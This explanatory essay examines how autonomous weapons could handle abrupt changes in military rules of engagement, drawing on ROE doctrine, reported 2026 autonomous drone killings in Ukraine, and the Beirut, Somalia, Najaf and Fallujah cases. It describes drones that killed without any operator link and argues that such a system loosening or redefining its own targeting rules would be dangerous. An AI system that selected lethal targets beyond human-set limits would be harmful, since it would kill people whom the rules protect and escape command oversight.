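# How autonomous military systems should handle abrupt shifts in rules of engagement

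## Rules of engagement and how they change

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a political or military authority stating when, where, how and against whom a unit may use force. Nearly every modern military works under them. An infantry battalion at war has very different rules from a navy enforcing sanctions, and engineers handing out water after an earthquake may have hardly any permission to shoot. A single unit's rules can also change within hours, when a ceasefire takes effect or a quiet peace mission comes under attack.

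Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention. If the rules of engagement (ROE) change after activation, it can use only the limits people set beforehand, its own sensor readings and any messages that still reach it. How it should respond is partly an engineering question, but it depends first on what ROE are and how people learn of a change.

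### How a change travels

Governments usually keep real ROE secret, so the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) provides an unclassified set that any country can use for training. According to the handbook, national governments authorise the rules, or the governing body of an organisation such as the UN does so with its members' agreement. Lower-level commanders may restrict the rules they receive but may not exceed them.

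In the United States, the secretary of defense approves a baseline called the Standing Rules of Engagement, and commanders add measures for their own theatre and mission. According to Just Security, the baseline dates from 1994 and the Pentagon has updated it infrequently since; the version in force in 2020 was fifteen years old. The abrupt changes happen in the measures that commanders add. These can change so quickly in the first days of an operation that the US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) advises legal advisers to keep rechecking the message traffic for anything they missed.

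A commander who finds the rules unclear or too tight sends a formal request up the chain of command, explaining why the unit needs the change and what will happen without it. Any headquarters along the way can reject the request. If it gets through, the deciding authority authorises or refuses the change. Once it is authorised, the commander issues an implementing message to the units below, sometimes holding back part of the new permission.

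In an invented case from Cole and colleagues, ships are enforcing UN sanctions against a country called Alpha. Warships from another country, Bravo, harass them, and smugglers operate inside Bravo's territorial sea. The commander asks for two new rules, one allowing force, including deadly force, against anyone who uses force to interfere with the mission, and one allowing the ships into Bravo's waters. The superior grants the first but refuses the second because the UN Secretary-General has diplomatic action pending, which no sensor on board could have detected.

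Every message in the sequence repeats the complete list of rules in force, so a commander needs to keep only the latest. This is sensible, but it doesn't prevent errors. The opening paragraph of the model reply authorises rule 20C, which the ships already had, while the list below it grants 20D, the rule the commander had requested. A staff officer would disregard the discrepancy, but anyone writing ROE as code would have to decide which paragraph takes precedence.

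Ordinary soldiers rarely see any of this. They get a pocket card with a short summary. When the rules change, the *Operational Law Handbook* suggests either printing the new card in a different colour and destroying the old ones, or putting an "as of" date on every card, so that soldiers can tell which card is current. Under fire, though, soldiers act on their training rather than reading a card, so a new rule doesn't fully change what they do until they are retrained. Software can replace an old instruction completely and at once, but only if the new one gets through.

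Drafters also disagree about what a commander may do when the rules do not mention an action. Under the Sanremo approach, the commander must assume that there is no authority for it beyond self-defence. Under the US baseline, a commander in the field may generally use any available weapon or tactic until a superior restricts it. A human commander can ask which was meant, but if an autonomous weapon loses contact halfway through a change, the default alone determines what it may do.

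### The law of war and the rules of policing

Rules of engagement (ROE) may be stricter than international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, but never looser. For instance, IHL does not prohibit an attack that will foreseeably kill civilians if the expected harm is not excessive in relation to the military advantage, but a commander's ROE can forbid any attack with foreseeable civilian harm. After US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of "stupid rules of engagement" in March 2026, Human Rights Watch replied in *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) that ROE must always follow the laws of war. A government can drop restrictions it added itself, but it is still bound by IHL.

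Police, by contrast, may use deadly force only against an imminent threat to life. An officer may not shoot someone for belonging to a gang, however violent the gang, and officers try less forceful means first when they have time. Soldiers often follow a similar approach outside war. Cole and colleagues describe a ladder of self-defence measures that runs from presence through warnings and physical pressure to batons and, last, firearms. The United States has separate rules for troops who support civil authorities at home, the Standing Rules for the Use of Force, and issues them in the same instruction as the Standing Rules of Engagement.

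The term "proportionality" also changes meaning between the two settings. In IHL it means weighing civilian harm against military gain, while in self-defence it means weighing the force against the threat, regardless of military gain.

Military rules of engagement (ROE) include both status-based rules, which permit attacking people because they belong to a hostile group, and conduct-based rules, which permit it only because of what they do. A single order can switch a force from one to the other. Once a US authority declares an armed group hostile, the basis for engaging its members moves "from conduct to status", as the *Operational Law Handbook* puts it, and troops no longer have to wait for a threat before attacking them.

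Conduct-based rules depend mainly on two terms, "hostile act" and "hostile intent". A hostile act is an attack, while hostile intent means signs that an attack is imminent. Under many ROE, either one permits force in self-defence. Soldiers have to use judgement to identify hostile intent. Cole and colleagues list possible signs, such as aiming a weapon, closing to within firing range or ignoring a warning, but add that no checklist is conclusive. Countries also interpret the terms differently. In US practice, "imminent" need not mean immediate, and troops should try to de-escalate if time permits but do not have to. The Sanremo text is stricter and allows force only where other means have failed, are unavailable or would not be enough.

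### An armed man at a roadside

Suppose a man stands beside a road holding a rifle, muzzle down, while a patrol drives towards him.

Suppose a wartime patrol meets a man with a rifle, and the patrol's government has declared his militia hostile. Once the soldiers have identified him as a member, the status-based rule lets them shoot him without warning, even before he raises the rifle, unless he is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture. If they cannot tell whether he belongs to the militia, they must decide based on his conduct.

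A few months later the militia signs a peace agreement, and the same patrol is there to stabilize the area. The man stands in the same spot with the same rifle. Now the soldiers may use deadly force only against a hostile act or hostile intent, or for a specific task listed in their ROE. Holding a rifle is not enough to justify it, but if he aims the rifle, they shout a warning when time allows, fire only aimed shots, and use no more force than needed to end the threat.

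Then the river floods, and the unit comes back with food at the government's invitation. For relief missions, Cole and colleagues first ask whether the soldiers need weapons at all and whether the host country has agreed to them. The man may be a local policeman guarding the warehouse. The soldiers may still defend themselves, but disarming or detaining him is probably up to the local authorities, and the soldiers would ordinarily wave and drive on.

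A camera on the vehicle would have recorded the same picture each time. What changed was on paper somewhere else.

The model soldier's card permits deadly force to protect "you", members of the unit and other people whom the ROE specify. An unmanned vehicle is none of these, so the card might not permit shooting someone who aims a rifle at it. The US definition of a hostile act, however, does cover attacks on designated property. Whether an unmanned system may defend itself therefore seems to depend on how the ROE are worded, and a card written for soldiers is a poor guide to that.

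### The three block war

General Charles Krulak, who led the US Marine Corps from 1995 to 1999, expected shifts like these to happen within a single day. *Fatally flawed* (Dorn and Varey, 2008) quotes a 1997 speech in which he described marines feeding refugees, then holding two warring tribes apart, and finally fighting a "highly lethal mid-intensity battle", all within three city blocks. He called this the three block war.

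*The strategic corporal* (Krulak, 1999) follows a Marine who must adjust to such changes on the spot. In a retelling for the Modern War Institute by Franklin Annis, a National Guard officer, Corporal Hernandez leads a squad giving out aid in a central African state suffering from famine, while peacekeeping and fighting go on in other blocks of the same city. He has to work out which block he is in and use the amount of force that fits it. He is "strategic" because cameras are everywhere, so his choice can help or wreck the whole mission. Krulak wanted to produce better corporals, and the Marines lengthened boot camp by ten days and added a 54-hour test with little food or sleep (Defense One, 2018).

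The idea was most influential in Canada, where General Rick Hillier made it a foundation of army training and planning from about 2005. The army dropped it in 2007, and Dorn and Varey think it was right to do so. Nobody had settled what the blocks were. Krulak's mid-intensity battle became a "high-intensity fight" in Canadian documents, and one policy statement extended the city blocks to oceans and airspace. The word "war" in the name also encouraged soldiers to resort to combat. In Afghanistan, where Canadian troops sometimes handed out aid straight after a fight, local people could hardly tell an aid convoy from an attack.

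Some of their evidence is weak. They point out that Canadian forces died at an annual rate of 1.5 percent of troops deployed in 2006 and 2007, more than double the British and American rates. But they acknowledge that Canada had concentrated its troops in Kandahar, one of the most dangerous provinces, so the high rate may be due more to the place than to the doctrine. Another objection, which they discuss more briefly, seems stronger. Soldiers who expect all three kinds of operation at once find it harder to notice that the situation has changed and now calls for a different kind altogether.

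Krulak's metaphor still holds up as a description. Dorn and Varey grant that it fits some of the confused tactical situations in southern Afghanistan, and Annis, who defends Krulak, concedes that packing so many missions into a small part of a city is a weakness of the concept. They disagree mainly about whether to plan for such situations. Dorn and Varey want militaries to avoid them, which is good advice for a government choosing a mission but little help to a patrol already caught in one of them.

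A "strategic corporal" is a junior leader whose decisions in the field can have strategic consequences. Thomas Feltey, a US Army officer, traced how commanders came to see the corporal as a liability and responded by watching junior leaders more closely. Designers of autonomous weapons face the same choice between judgement on the spot and decisions sent back up the chain of command, but they cannot put a drone through the basic training a corporal receives.

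### Four kinds of change

An ordered change in the rules of engagement is one that a competent authority announces, such as a ceasefire or a new mandate. An unannounced change happens when the facts alter what is permitted before any new order arrives. A soldier can get into trouble by missing an order in the first case, or by misreading the situation on the street in the second. Either kind of change can tighten the rules, permitting less force than before, or loosen them, permitting more.

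| | Tightening | Loosening |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordered** | A task force commander restricts artillery fire at targets that no observer is watching, which the rules from above had allowed. | A government declares a militia hostile, and troops may now attack its members on sight. |
| **Unannounced** | An enemy soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands. | The man at the roadside, under conduct-based rules, aims at the patrol. |

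Orders that loosen rules of engagement are not rare. CBS News reported in *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* that one such order widened the range of people US forces could target.

When a change to the rules of engagement is ordered, the main difficulty is communicating it. The message must arrive, come from someone authorized to send it, and be clear to the recipient. Other changes come without any message, because what the rules permit shifts while their wording stays the same. International humanitarian law adds to the difficulty of these unannounced changes by requiring an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is protected.

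Who is harmed when a force misses a change in the rules depends on whether the rules were tightened or loosened. A force that misses a tightening may kill someone whom the rules now protect. Missing a loosening can also lead to deaths, among the force's own members or the people it came to defend, because the force holds its fire when it is allowed to shoot.

A single change can tighten some rules and loosen others. A peace agreement, for example, might end the permission to attack a militia on sight but allow soldiers to use force to protect aid convoys. It therefore makes more sense to classify individual permissions than whole sets of rules.

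### Autonomous weapons in use in 2026

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on who or what picks the target, and many real systems are borderline cases. In Ukraine, both sides field drones that sometimes complete the last seconds of an attack alone, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of *New York Times* reporting. Such drones are attractive partly because they can resist electronic jamming. If a pilot chose the target before the drone took over, the selection was still human. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* account of a more autonomous attack, in which three Ukrainian drones flew towards a Russian position and determined among themselves when to strike.

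Claims of full autonomy predate this war's drones. Tobias Vestner's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (Lieber Institute, 2024) mentions an American anti-ship missile, the LRASM, that can reportedly select and engage targets by itself, and a Turkish Kargu-2 drone that allegedly pursued and attacked people in Libya in March 2020. If the Libya allegation is true, headlines that call a later case the first may be wrong.

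Two reports from 2026 describe killings in Ukraine. *New Scientist* published the earlier one on 10 June, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The magazine's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He said Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front in 2024 in what he called "Terminator mode", and the drones attacked whatever they found in a chosen area. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all." At least two Russian soldiers reportedly died. His company has not repeated the trial. Later coverage relies on what he told the magazine, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treats the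 test as unconfirmed.

The other report is supported by physical wreckage. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Kramer (2026) broke the story in the *New York Times* that August, in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Ukrainian officials are a party to the war, but outside specialists also examined the wreckage, which included a commercial Nvidia computer.

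According to The Insider's summary of the *Times* findings, operators directed the drone to that particular gas station, and the software chose its target only in the final stretch of the flight, so "guided entirely by AI" is a little too strong. The software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get round a building and blew up short of them. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, observes that the operators had selected "a target category, not a victim". The attack still fits the definition because the software chose the final object, though people had already narrowed the choice to one site.

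Both weapons flew without a link to an operator, so a ceasefire that began after launch would not have stopped either of them. They would also have missed unannounced changes. Drones that kill whatever they find in an area would kill a soldier with his hands up, and training software to find propane tanks does not enable it to detect people sheltering nearby.

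## Peace missions that turned violent in Beirut and Somalia

Soldiers, like a drone without a radio link, can end up working under rules that no longer fit, even though they have radios, officers and their own eyes. In Beirut in 1983, US Marines were still following peacetime rules after war had resumed in the city, and a single bombing killed 241 American military personnel. In Somalia ten years later, Canadian paratroopers with hurriedly written rules shot at fleeing thieves, and some of them tortured a teenage prisoner to death.

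### The Marines' "presence" in Beirut

The Marines landed on 29 September 1982, after the massacres at Sabra and Shatila, as part of a multinational force with French, Italian and later British troops. Their orders were to "establish an environment" in which the Lebanese army could operate around the capital. After the bombing, the Long Commission, a Pentagon inquiry chaired by Admiral Robert Long, found that commanders at different levels had understood this "presence" mission differently (DOD Commission, 1983). The Marine commanders in Beirut thought their troops should be visible without looking threatening, and judged each new security measure partly by that standard.

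Washington ordered normal peacetime rules of engagement. Marines could use force only to defend themselves or Lebanese soldiers operating with them. The rules defined a hostile act as an actual attack with a weapon, but they also mentioned a "hostile threat" without defining it. If armed outsiders crossed the Marines' lines, the Marines were to tell them they could not proceed and, if they stayed, ask for guidance.

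According to the Long Commission, the force's safety depended on four conditions: calm surroundings, Lebanese soldiers to guard the area, a short stay, and evacuation if anyone attacked. Planners expected the operation to last about sixty days.

The Marines' second deployment to Beirut lasted far longer than the first, and the calm ended in the spring of 1983. A grenade wounded five Marines on 16 March. On 18 April a truck bomb destroyed a large part of the US embassy and killed more than 60 people. In August shells began landing at the airport where the Marines were based, and on 28 August the Marines returned fire for the first time. In September US warships shelled militias that were fighting the Lebanese army for the high ground above the airport. After that, many Lebanese no longer saw the Americans as neutral. The message authorising the naval fire included the caveat that nothing in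 it "shall be construed as changing the mission or ROE". The navy was therefore supporting one side in a civil war while sentries at the airport still had peacetime rules of engagement.

Conduct-based rules are supposed to work without a new order when a peace mission turns violent, but the definition of a hostile act in Beirut was too narrow for that. It covered only firing, launching or releasing a weapon, and a driver crashing a truck through a fence had not yet done any of these.

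### The Blue Card and the White Card

After the embassy bombing, a group of Marines went to guard the buildings where the embassy had moved its offices. On 1 May their commander asked for rules to deal with hostile vehicles and pedestrians, and the US European Command supplied them on 7 May. Trying to breach a barrier or roadblock at those buildings now counted as a hostile act. The embassy guards carried these rules on a Blue Card.

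Everyone else got a White Card, which told Marines on post to keep a loaded magazine in the rifle but no round in the chamber, and to chamber one only on an officer's instruction or in immediate self-defence. It also told them to call local forces to help in any act of self-defence. In its account of a handover in February 1983, the U.S. Marine Corps' *U.S. Marines in Lebanon, 1982-1984* describes a wallet card with much the same first rule, so the White Card may have largely reissued the old rules.

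Each Marine had to carry the right card and know what was on it, so nobody was in doubt about which card applied. The misunderstanding was between European Command and the Marine commander. European Command believed that its original rules already allowed the commander to stop a hostile vehicle by force anywhere, and it had written the extra rules only because guarding an embassy went beyond the Marines' own self-defence. The Marine commander read the same messages and concluded that the new permission belonged to the embassy guards alone. This was reasonable, because when headquarters spells out a permission for one place, its absence everywhere else looks deliberate.

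The two readings coexisted for more than five months. Late on the day of the barracks bombing, the Marines' superiors in Beirut asked for authority to fire on speeding vehicles that ignored signals to stop. European Command replied two days later that the existing rules already gave that authority. A month after that, it gave the same answer to a request to use force against anyone entering a Marine position without authorisation. Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, had worried about "very vague rules of engagement", according to the American Legion's *They Came in Peace*.

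Accounts differ on when the rules became inadequate. According to a volume of the U.S. Marine Corps official history, nothing required a change until September 1983. The Long Commission concluded that the rules at the airport were neither effective nor adequate from the embassy bombing in April onwards. The Commission seems right, because by May headquarters had already accepted that trucks could be weapons and had written a rule about them.

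### The attack on the barracks

Some sentries at the airport had even less freedom than the White Card allowed. The Marine commander had ordered the guards at four interior posts to keep magazines out of their rifles, so that no accidental shot would hit a civilian. The risk was real, since the airport was open to the public and about 3,000 vehicles came and went every day. Every Marine the Long Commission interviewed was uneasy about the restriction.

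At about 6:22 on the morning of Sunday 23 October, a yellow Mercedes truck carrying a bomb equivalent to more than 12,000 pounds of TNT accelerated across the public car park, drove over the barbed wire and passed between Posts 6 and 7. The sentry at Post 7 suspected a bomb at once. He inserted a magazine, chambered a round, shouldered his rifle and aimed, but by then the truck was inside the building. *The Making of a Tragedy* (2023) quotes Lance Corporal Eddie DiFranco, one of the few surviving witnesses, who recalled that as soon as he saw the truck, "I knew what was going to happen". It also reports that a second bomber destroyed the French barracks less than a minute later, killing 58.

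The sentries recognised the threat before the truck reached the building, but they had no weapon ready to fire. Witnesses put the truck's speed at more than 35 miles an hour. At that speed, it would have covered the 330 feet between the road and the building in about six and a half seconds. An automated gun with perfect recognition software would have done no better if someone had to unlock it first.

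### How far the rules were to blame

The Long Commission concluded that the mission statement, the original ROE and the two cards had created a "mind-set" that left the Marines less ready for such an attack. Marines who had served at both the embassy and the airport confirmed that the airport had come to seem less dangerous. The Commission also blamed commanders. The battalion commander had put about 350 people, a quarter of his command, in one building and had relaxed the prescribed alert procedures. His superior had accepted both decisions. Commanders further up had visited and recommended no improvements to security. Intelligence reports had provided more than 100 warnings of car bombs between May and November, but few included details of how or when an attack would come.

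The bomb was so large that it is hard to blame the deaths on the rules. The Long Commission believed that it would probably have caused major damage and many casualties even if it had gone off on the road. The guard posts had no anti-tank weapons, so a sentry's best hope was to kill the driver with a rifle. The Commission could not determine whether full compliance with the alert procedures would have prevented some of the deaths. The Marines lost a chance to stop the truck because the rules were not loosened, but nobody knows how likely they would have been to succeed.

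Looser rules would have had victims too. At 3,000 vehicles a day, a sentry or sensor that mistook one vehicle in a thousand for an attacker would flag three innocent drivers daily. A commander might still accept a looser rule if barriers and warning signs slowed the traffic first, but it is understandable that one with orders to look peaceful did not ask for it.

### From Bossasso to Belet Huen

In Beirut the mission stayed the same while conditions around it changed, whereas Canada changed both the mission and the location of its Somalia deployment within about three weeks. *Dishonoured Legacy*, the 1997 report of the Commission of Inquiry into the Deployment of Canadian Forces to Somalia, describes how the Canadian Airborne Regiment prepared in the autumn of 1992 for Operation Cordon, a UN peacekeeping mission based at the port of Bossasso. In early December the government instead committed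 the regiment to Operation Deliverance, as part of a US-led coalition with UN authority to impose order by force. Nobody yet knew where in Somalia the Canadians would serve. On 28 December Canada agreed to take charge of the area around Belet Huen.

Staff in Ottawa wrote the new rules of engagement within a week of the 5 December warning order, without a detailed statement of the mission or the government's aims. *Law Applicable to Canadian Forces in Somalia 1992/93* (Simpson, 1997) explains that Canada's navy and air force had standing systems for writing such rules, but the army had always improvised them for each mission. The Chief of the Defence Staff, the country's top military officer, approved the rules on 11 December.

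Two days later an advance party of more than 200 soldiers received a summary card as they boarded the bus to leave. Headquarters then produced a different card, which was ready on 23 December. French-speaking soldiers had no version in their own language until then. One major first received the card in Belet Huen in January. One version of the card made the use of force depend on necessity and proportionality, while others left both out.

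Nobody trained the soldiers on the Somalia rules before they left. Major Pommet, one of their company commanders, said they had prepared for the earlier mission by practising with rules written for the former Yugoslavia. The Inquiry found that they got no organised training in Somalia either, although a few officers did what they could. Pommet called his soldiers together several times, described a situation and asked what they would do.

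### "Hostile act" and the thief

Simpson, a former head of the Canadian military's legal branch, reprints the rules in full. The rules defined a hostile act as one in which an opposing force "attacks or otherwise uses armed force against Canadian forces, Canadian citizens, their property", or does the same to aid workers, relief supplies and civilians. They defined hostile intent as "the threat of imminent use of force" and gave the example of aiming a weapon. Canadian troops could use deadly force against either.

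None of this mentions theft, which became a constant problem as Somalis slipped through the wire around the Canadian camps. On 28 January 1993 Lieutenant-Colonel Mathieu, who commanded the battle group, told his officers that soldiers could use deadly force against Somalis found inside a camp or making off with Canadian equipment, whether or not they were armed.

The text only slightly supports this reading. The definition of a hostile act requires an attack or armed force, and a man carrying off a jerrycan is using neither. He would meet it if crossing the wire counted as an attack and Canadian equipment counted as property or relief supplies. The Inquiry concluded that Mathieu's direction went well beyond what the drafters had authorised. Under the rules, only the Chief of the Defence Staff could approve a change.

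Attempts to clarify the direction made it more confusing. Some soldiers thought "kit" included water bottles, and others later understood it to mean only critical equipment, a term nobody defined. Mathieu told them to aim "between the skirt and the flip-flops", meaning at the legs, though they had been trained to aim at the centre of the body. He had also described hostile intent as a weapon held "parallel to the ground". The commander of an armoured squadron thought this unworkable in an area where so many people carried guns. Pommet and another major questioned whether the direction was legal, and the company commanders agreed among themselves not to shoot at children.

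The Inquiry criticized the rules themselves, perhaps too harshly, for omitting any guidance on an attacker who breaks off and runs, and for leaving the impression that soldiers could answer unarmed harassment with deadly force. Yet in the text that Simpson reprints, deadly force is "a measure of last resort", and soldiers may engage "only until the hostile force no longer poses an immediate threat". Another paragraph limits them to minimum force against unarmed crowds. Read as a whole, the rules did not allow deadly force against an unarmed thief who was running away. A military lawyer who reviewed them that April still wanted them to cover fleeing thieves explicitly, which would have helped. But most soldiers were working from a card and from what their commander had told them, so the limits in the full text did little to guide them.

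### The shootings of 4 March and the death of Shidane Arone

On the night of 4 March 1993 the regiment's reconnaissance platoon was guarding a Canadian compound. The platoon's commander, Captain Rainville, had told his men that any Somali who tried to get through the wire was committing a hostile act. They shot two Somali men, killing Ahmed Afraraho Aruush and wounding the other. Headquarters in Ottawa was immediately concerned that both men had been running away when they were shot. In the Inquiry's view, no proper understanding of the rules could justify luring Somalis in with food as bait, or shooting unarmed civilians in the back.

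Major Armstrong, the medical officer who examined Aruush's body, concluded that someone had "dispatched" him (finished him off) and alerted the commanding officer. Mathieu gave the investigation to a captain under his own command. The captain's report found that the shooting was within the ROE and praised the platoon.

Twelve days later, soldiers of 2 Commando, one of the regiment's companies, were holding a Somali teenager named Shidane Arone in the Canadian compound. They tortured him and he died. According to the Inquiry's summary of its findings, earlier shootings, mistreatment of prisoners and alleged beatings had gone unpunished, and this may have prepared the way for the killing.

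### What the change of rules explains

The Inquiry also offered another explanation, the state of the regiment before it left Canada. In October 1992, members of 2 Commando had illegally set off military pyrotechnics at a party, and someone had burned the car of a duty sergeant or corporal. A search turned up stolen ammunition. The commanding officer at the time wanted to leave 2 Commando in Canada unless the culprits came forward, but his superior objected, and nearly all the suspects went to Somalia. The Inquiry judged the regiment unfit for any operation that autumn. Once in Somalia, its troops accidentally or negligently fired their personal weapons 20 times.

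Arone's death had very little to do with the ROE, because no version of the rules, however garbled, allowed soldiers to beat a prisoner. The rules required soldiers to hand detainees over to the appropriate authorities, but the drafters left it unclear whether that meant the Americans, the Red Cross or the UN. That ambiguity might have kept prisoners in Canadian hands for longer.

Throughout February, soldiers regularly fired at Somalis who tried to breach the wire, and one bullet aimed at a thief passed through another company's lines. Soldiers outside 2 Commando were doing this too, so a single bad company can't account for the shootings. Mathieu's direction of 28 January explains them better, although it doesn't explain the use of bait on 4 March.

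The switch of missions in December explains the late cards and missing training, which caused much of the confusion when the soldiers arrived. It is a weaker excuse by March, when most of them had been in the country for about two months and their leaders could have trained them there. Pommet's company had the same rules as the others, and his understanding of them impressed a military board that visited that spring. But the board's president had "grave concern" about how well the battle group, particularly 2 Commando, understood the rules. This suggests that the same bad rules did less harm where an officer had taught them, though the companies also differed in their officers and history.

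Much of this would not apply to an autonomous weapon, because software doesn't resent thieves and has no comrades to protect from an investigation. But Mathieu's direction might have done more damage if it had been given to software instead of soldiers. A weapon instructed to engage anyone leaving the camp with Canadian kit would have fired at a child with a water bottle, because the majors' private agreement would not have changed its instructions.

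Software could, on the other hand, reject any change that did not come from the Chief of the Defence Staff. To be of use here, the lock would have to cover definitions as well as rules. Mathieu left the wording of the ROE alone and told his soldiers what counted as hostile. (A Canadian commander in Somalia might not have been allowed an autonomous weapon at all, since the rules banned "unattended means of force", including mines and booby traps.)

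### Who confirms that the new rules have been understood

In April 1993 Vice-Admiral Murray, a senior officer in Ottawa, asked the Canadian commander in Somalia, Colonel Labbé, to confirm that leaders had read and understood the ROE. Labbé replied that the soldiers had exercised on them "hundreds of times". The Inquiry found overwhelming evidence of the opposite. On 23 May, eleven weeks after Aruush's death, Mathieu wrote in his notebook that there "seems to be some confusion on ROE ref looters".

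Asking the chain of command whether it has understood the rules is therefore a poor test. The Inquiry recommended that Canada verify and test the rules before declaring a unit ready, monitor how all ranks interpret them, and follow any change with more training. An autonomous weapon can easily confirm receipt by sending back an exact copy of the rules it now holds, but that copy would match what was sent even if whoever turned the order into code had misread it.

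Pommet's method would work better. Before a new rule set takes effect, someone can run the software through a list of situations and compare its choices with the answers the issuing headquarters expects. The person who wrote the rules should not be the only examiner. In March 1993 Ottawa assigned the review of the Somalia rules to the officer who had drafted them, and he concluded they needed no changes.

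Headquarters should also have to write down its answers first, which would have been worth doing in Beirut. If someone had asked European Command and the Marine commander in May 1983 whether a sentry at Post 6 could shoot the driver of a truck coming through the wire, European Command would have said yes and the Marine commander no, judging by what each believed.

### When the surroundings turn hostile and the rules stay peaceful

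The original orders for Beirut told the force to be ready to withdraw if anyone attacked it. But nobody was responsible for deciding when to withdraw, and the force stayed through repeated attacks. On 18 October 1983, five days before the bombing, European Command recommended reassessing the mission and considering withdrawal. The Marines left after the Lebanese army collapsed in February 1984. By then, according to Pugh (2012), the Pentagon had long been trying to end a mission it had never wanted.

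Designers could attach such assumptions to an autonomous weapon's rules in a form the weapon can check. If the rules assume that nobody is shelling the base, the weapon should alert a named officer when the first shell lands, and the officer must confirm the rules, change them or withdraw the weapon. While it waits for the decision, the weapon could sound alarms or close a barrier, since neither requires permission to shoot.

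An autonomous system should not loosen its own rules. The Canadian case in Somalia shows the danger of people under pressure stretching the word "hostile" on the spot, and a machine that redefined its own targets would be harder to challenge than a lieutenant-colonel. The obvious alternative is to withhold the action and defer to a human. But if the weapon defers only once the truck is through the wire, the human has about six seconds to decide, and in practice deferral amounts to refusing to fire. The system has to refer the question to commanders when the assumption behind its rules fails. In Beirut that was in April, when the embassy was bombed, and headquarters would have had six months to answer before the truck attack.

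## Combat troops facing civilian crowds in Najaf and Fallujah, 2003

In Iraq in April 2003, American infantry fresh from combat had minutes to decide what to do about crowds of angry civilians, unlike the commanders responsible for Beirut, who had months to reconsider their rules of engagement. In Najaf a battalion commander told his soldiers to kneel and then led them away, and nobody died. In Fallujah, less than four weeks later, soldiers fired on a protest outside a school, and the director of the town's hospital counted 17 dead.

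### The order to kneel in Najaf

On Tuesday 1 April the 1st Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division was still fighting its way into Najaf with helicopters, mortars and artillery, according to a dispatch in The State Press (2003). By Thursday residents were bringing the soldiers coffee and bread. Members of a local militia that had sided with the Americans now wore green armbands and carried AK-47s openly. Until then, soldiers had treated anyone with a weapon as a combatant and could shoot him if they judged him a threat. Major Blain Reeves said that now "not everyone carrying a gun is a bad guy", according to a second story in The State Press (2003).

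As the rules tightened, Lieutenant Colonel Christopher Hughes led some of his battalion towards the Mosque of Ali, one of the holiest places in Shia Islam. (Most accounts date this to Thursday, but CNN's, relayed by Dawn, gives Wednesday.) A senior cleric who lived on the same street as the mosque had agreed to meet the Americans. Nobody had told the townspeople of the meeting, and about 200 of them blocked the road. According to CBS News' *A Calm Colonel's Strategic Victory*, agitators had spread the lie that the soldiers were coming to seize the mosque and arrest the cleric.

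Colonel Hughes told his soldiers to smile, point their weapons away from people and "take a knee". The crowd's mood eased, and he ordered everyone to withdraw. He later said that a single shot in the air could have started a massacre. Lacey, reporting for *Time*, thought the smiling helped to win the crowd over. *The State Press* gave a less favorable account, describing a small riot after which Hughes left without seeing the imam. Hughes was right to withdraw, even though he had not done what he went there to do.

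The withdrawal also matched what his superiors wanted. The division had put the mosque on a no-bomb list. More than 150 Iraqi fighters were inside, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Troops Back Off at Shrine*, and American officials said their troops had refused to return fire coming from the mosque the day before. In an extract from *In the Company of Soldiers*, Rick Atkinson recalls hearing the brigade commander say he had declared the shrine a demilitarized zone.

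### The shootings in Fallujah

The 82nd Airborne Division reached Fallujah on 23 April, after fighting farther south. Colonel Arnold Bray, the brigade commander, said his troops came to "show presence", a term also used for the Marines' mission in Beirut. About 150 of them moved into a primary school. They scanned the neighbourhood with night-vision equipment, as soldiers guarding a perimeter normally do, and residents believed they were spying on women. By 28 April the company had agreed to leave and had packed to go the next day, when the school was supposed to reopen.

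Human Rights Watch's *Violent Response* reconstructs that evening, which fell on Saddam Hussein's birthday. About 150 people gathered outside the battalion's headquarters on the main street. Lieutenant Colonel Eric Nantz, the battalion commander, drove up and down with a loudspeaker, warning that soldiers might treat gunfire as a hostile act. The crowd later returned and threw rocks, and a warning shot over their heads scattered them. At about ten o'clock, between 100 and 250 people set off for the school.

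Second Lieutenant Wesley Davidson commanded the platoon guarding it. By his account, people were firing into the air as they approached. His soldiers threw a smoke canister and sent up illumination rounds, but the crowd stayed. The soldiers saw armed men on the roofs opposite and held their fire. Then, he said, two men started shooting from behind a taxi and others from within the crowd, and his platoon fired back with rifles and machine guns.

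All twenty Iraqi witnesses and participants Human Rights Watch interviewed said nobody in the demonstration had a gun, though many agreed that people were shooting elsewhere in town. Colonel Bray said his soldiers had engaged seven gunmen. The hospital director said 75 people were wounded. Human Rights Watch identified ten of the dead, including a 13-year-old boy.

Two days later a US convoy drove past another protest. A rock hit a soldier in the lead vehicle, which fired a warning shot into the air, and then the last vehicle fired a machine gun. Three more Iraqis died and at least sixteen were wounded. The military said the crowd had fired on the convoy, but Human Rights Watch found no clear evidence of that. The rear gunner may have mistaken the warning shot for an attack, though no witness or officer suggested this. Anyone designing a group of armed machines would need to prevent that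 mistake.

### Who fired first at the school

The physical evidence fits the protesters' story better. Human Rights Watch found a few shallow marks on the school, which could have come from either bullets or rocks. Across the street, more than 100 rounds had hit the walls, and seven of the nine houses had significant damage, which is hard to reconcile with the "precision fire" that Nantz described. More than 30 rounds had struck the taxi, all from behind. Its owner said he was reversing out of his driveway to help his wounded brother. The soldiers said it was rolling along the street, but in that case they would have hit its side.

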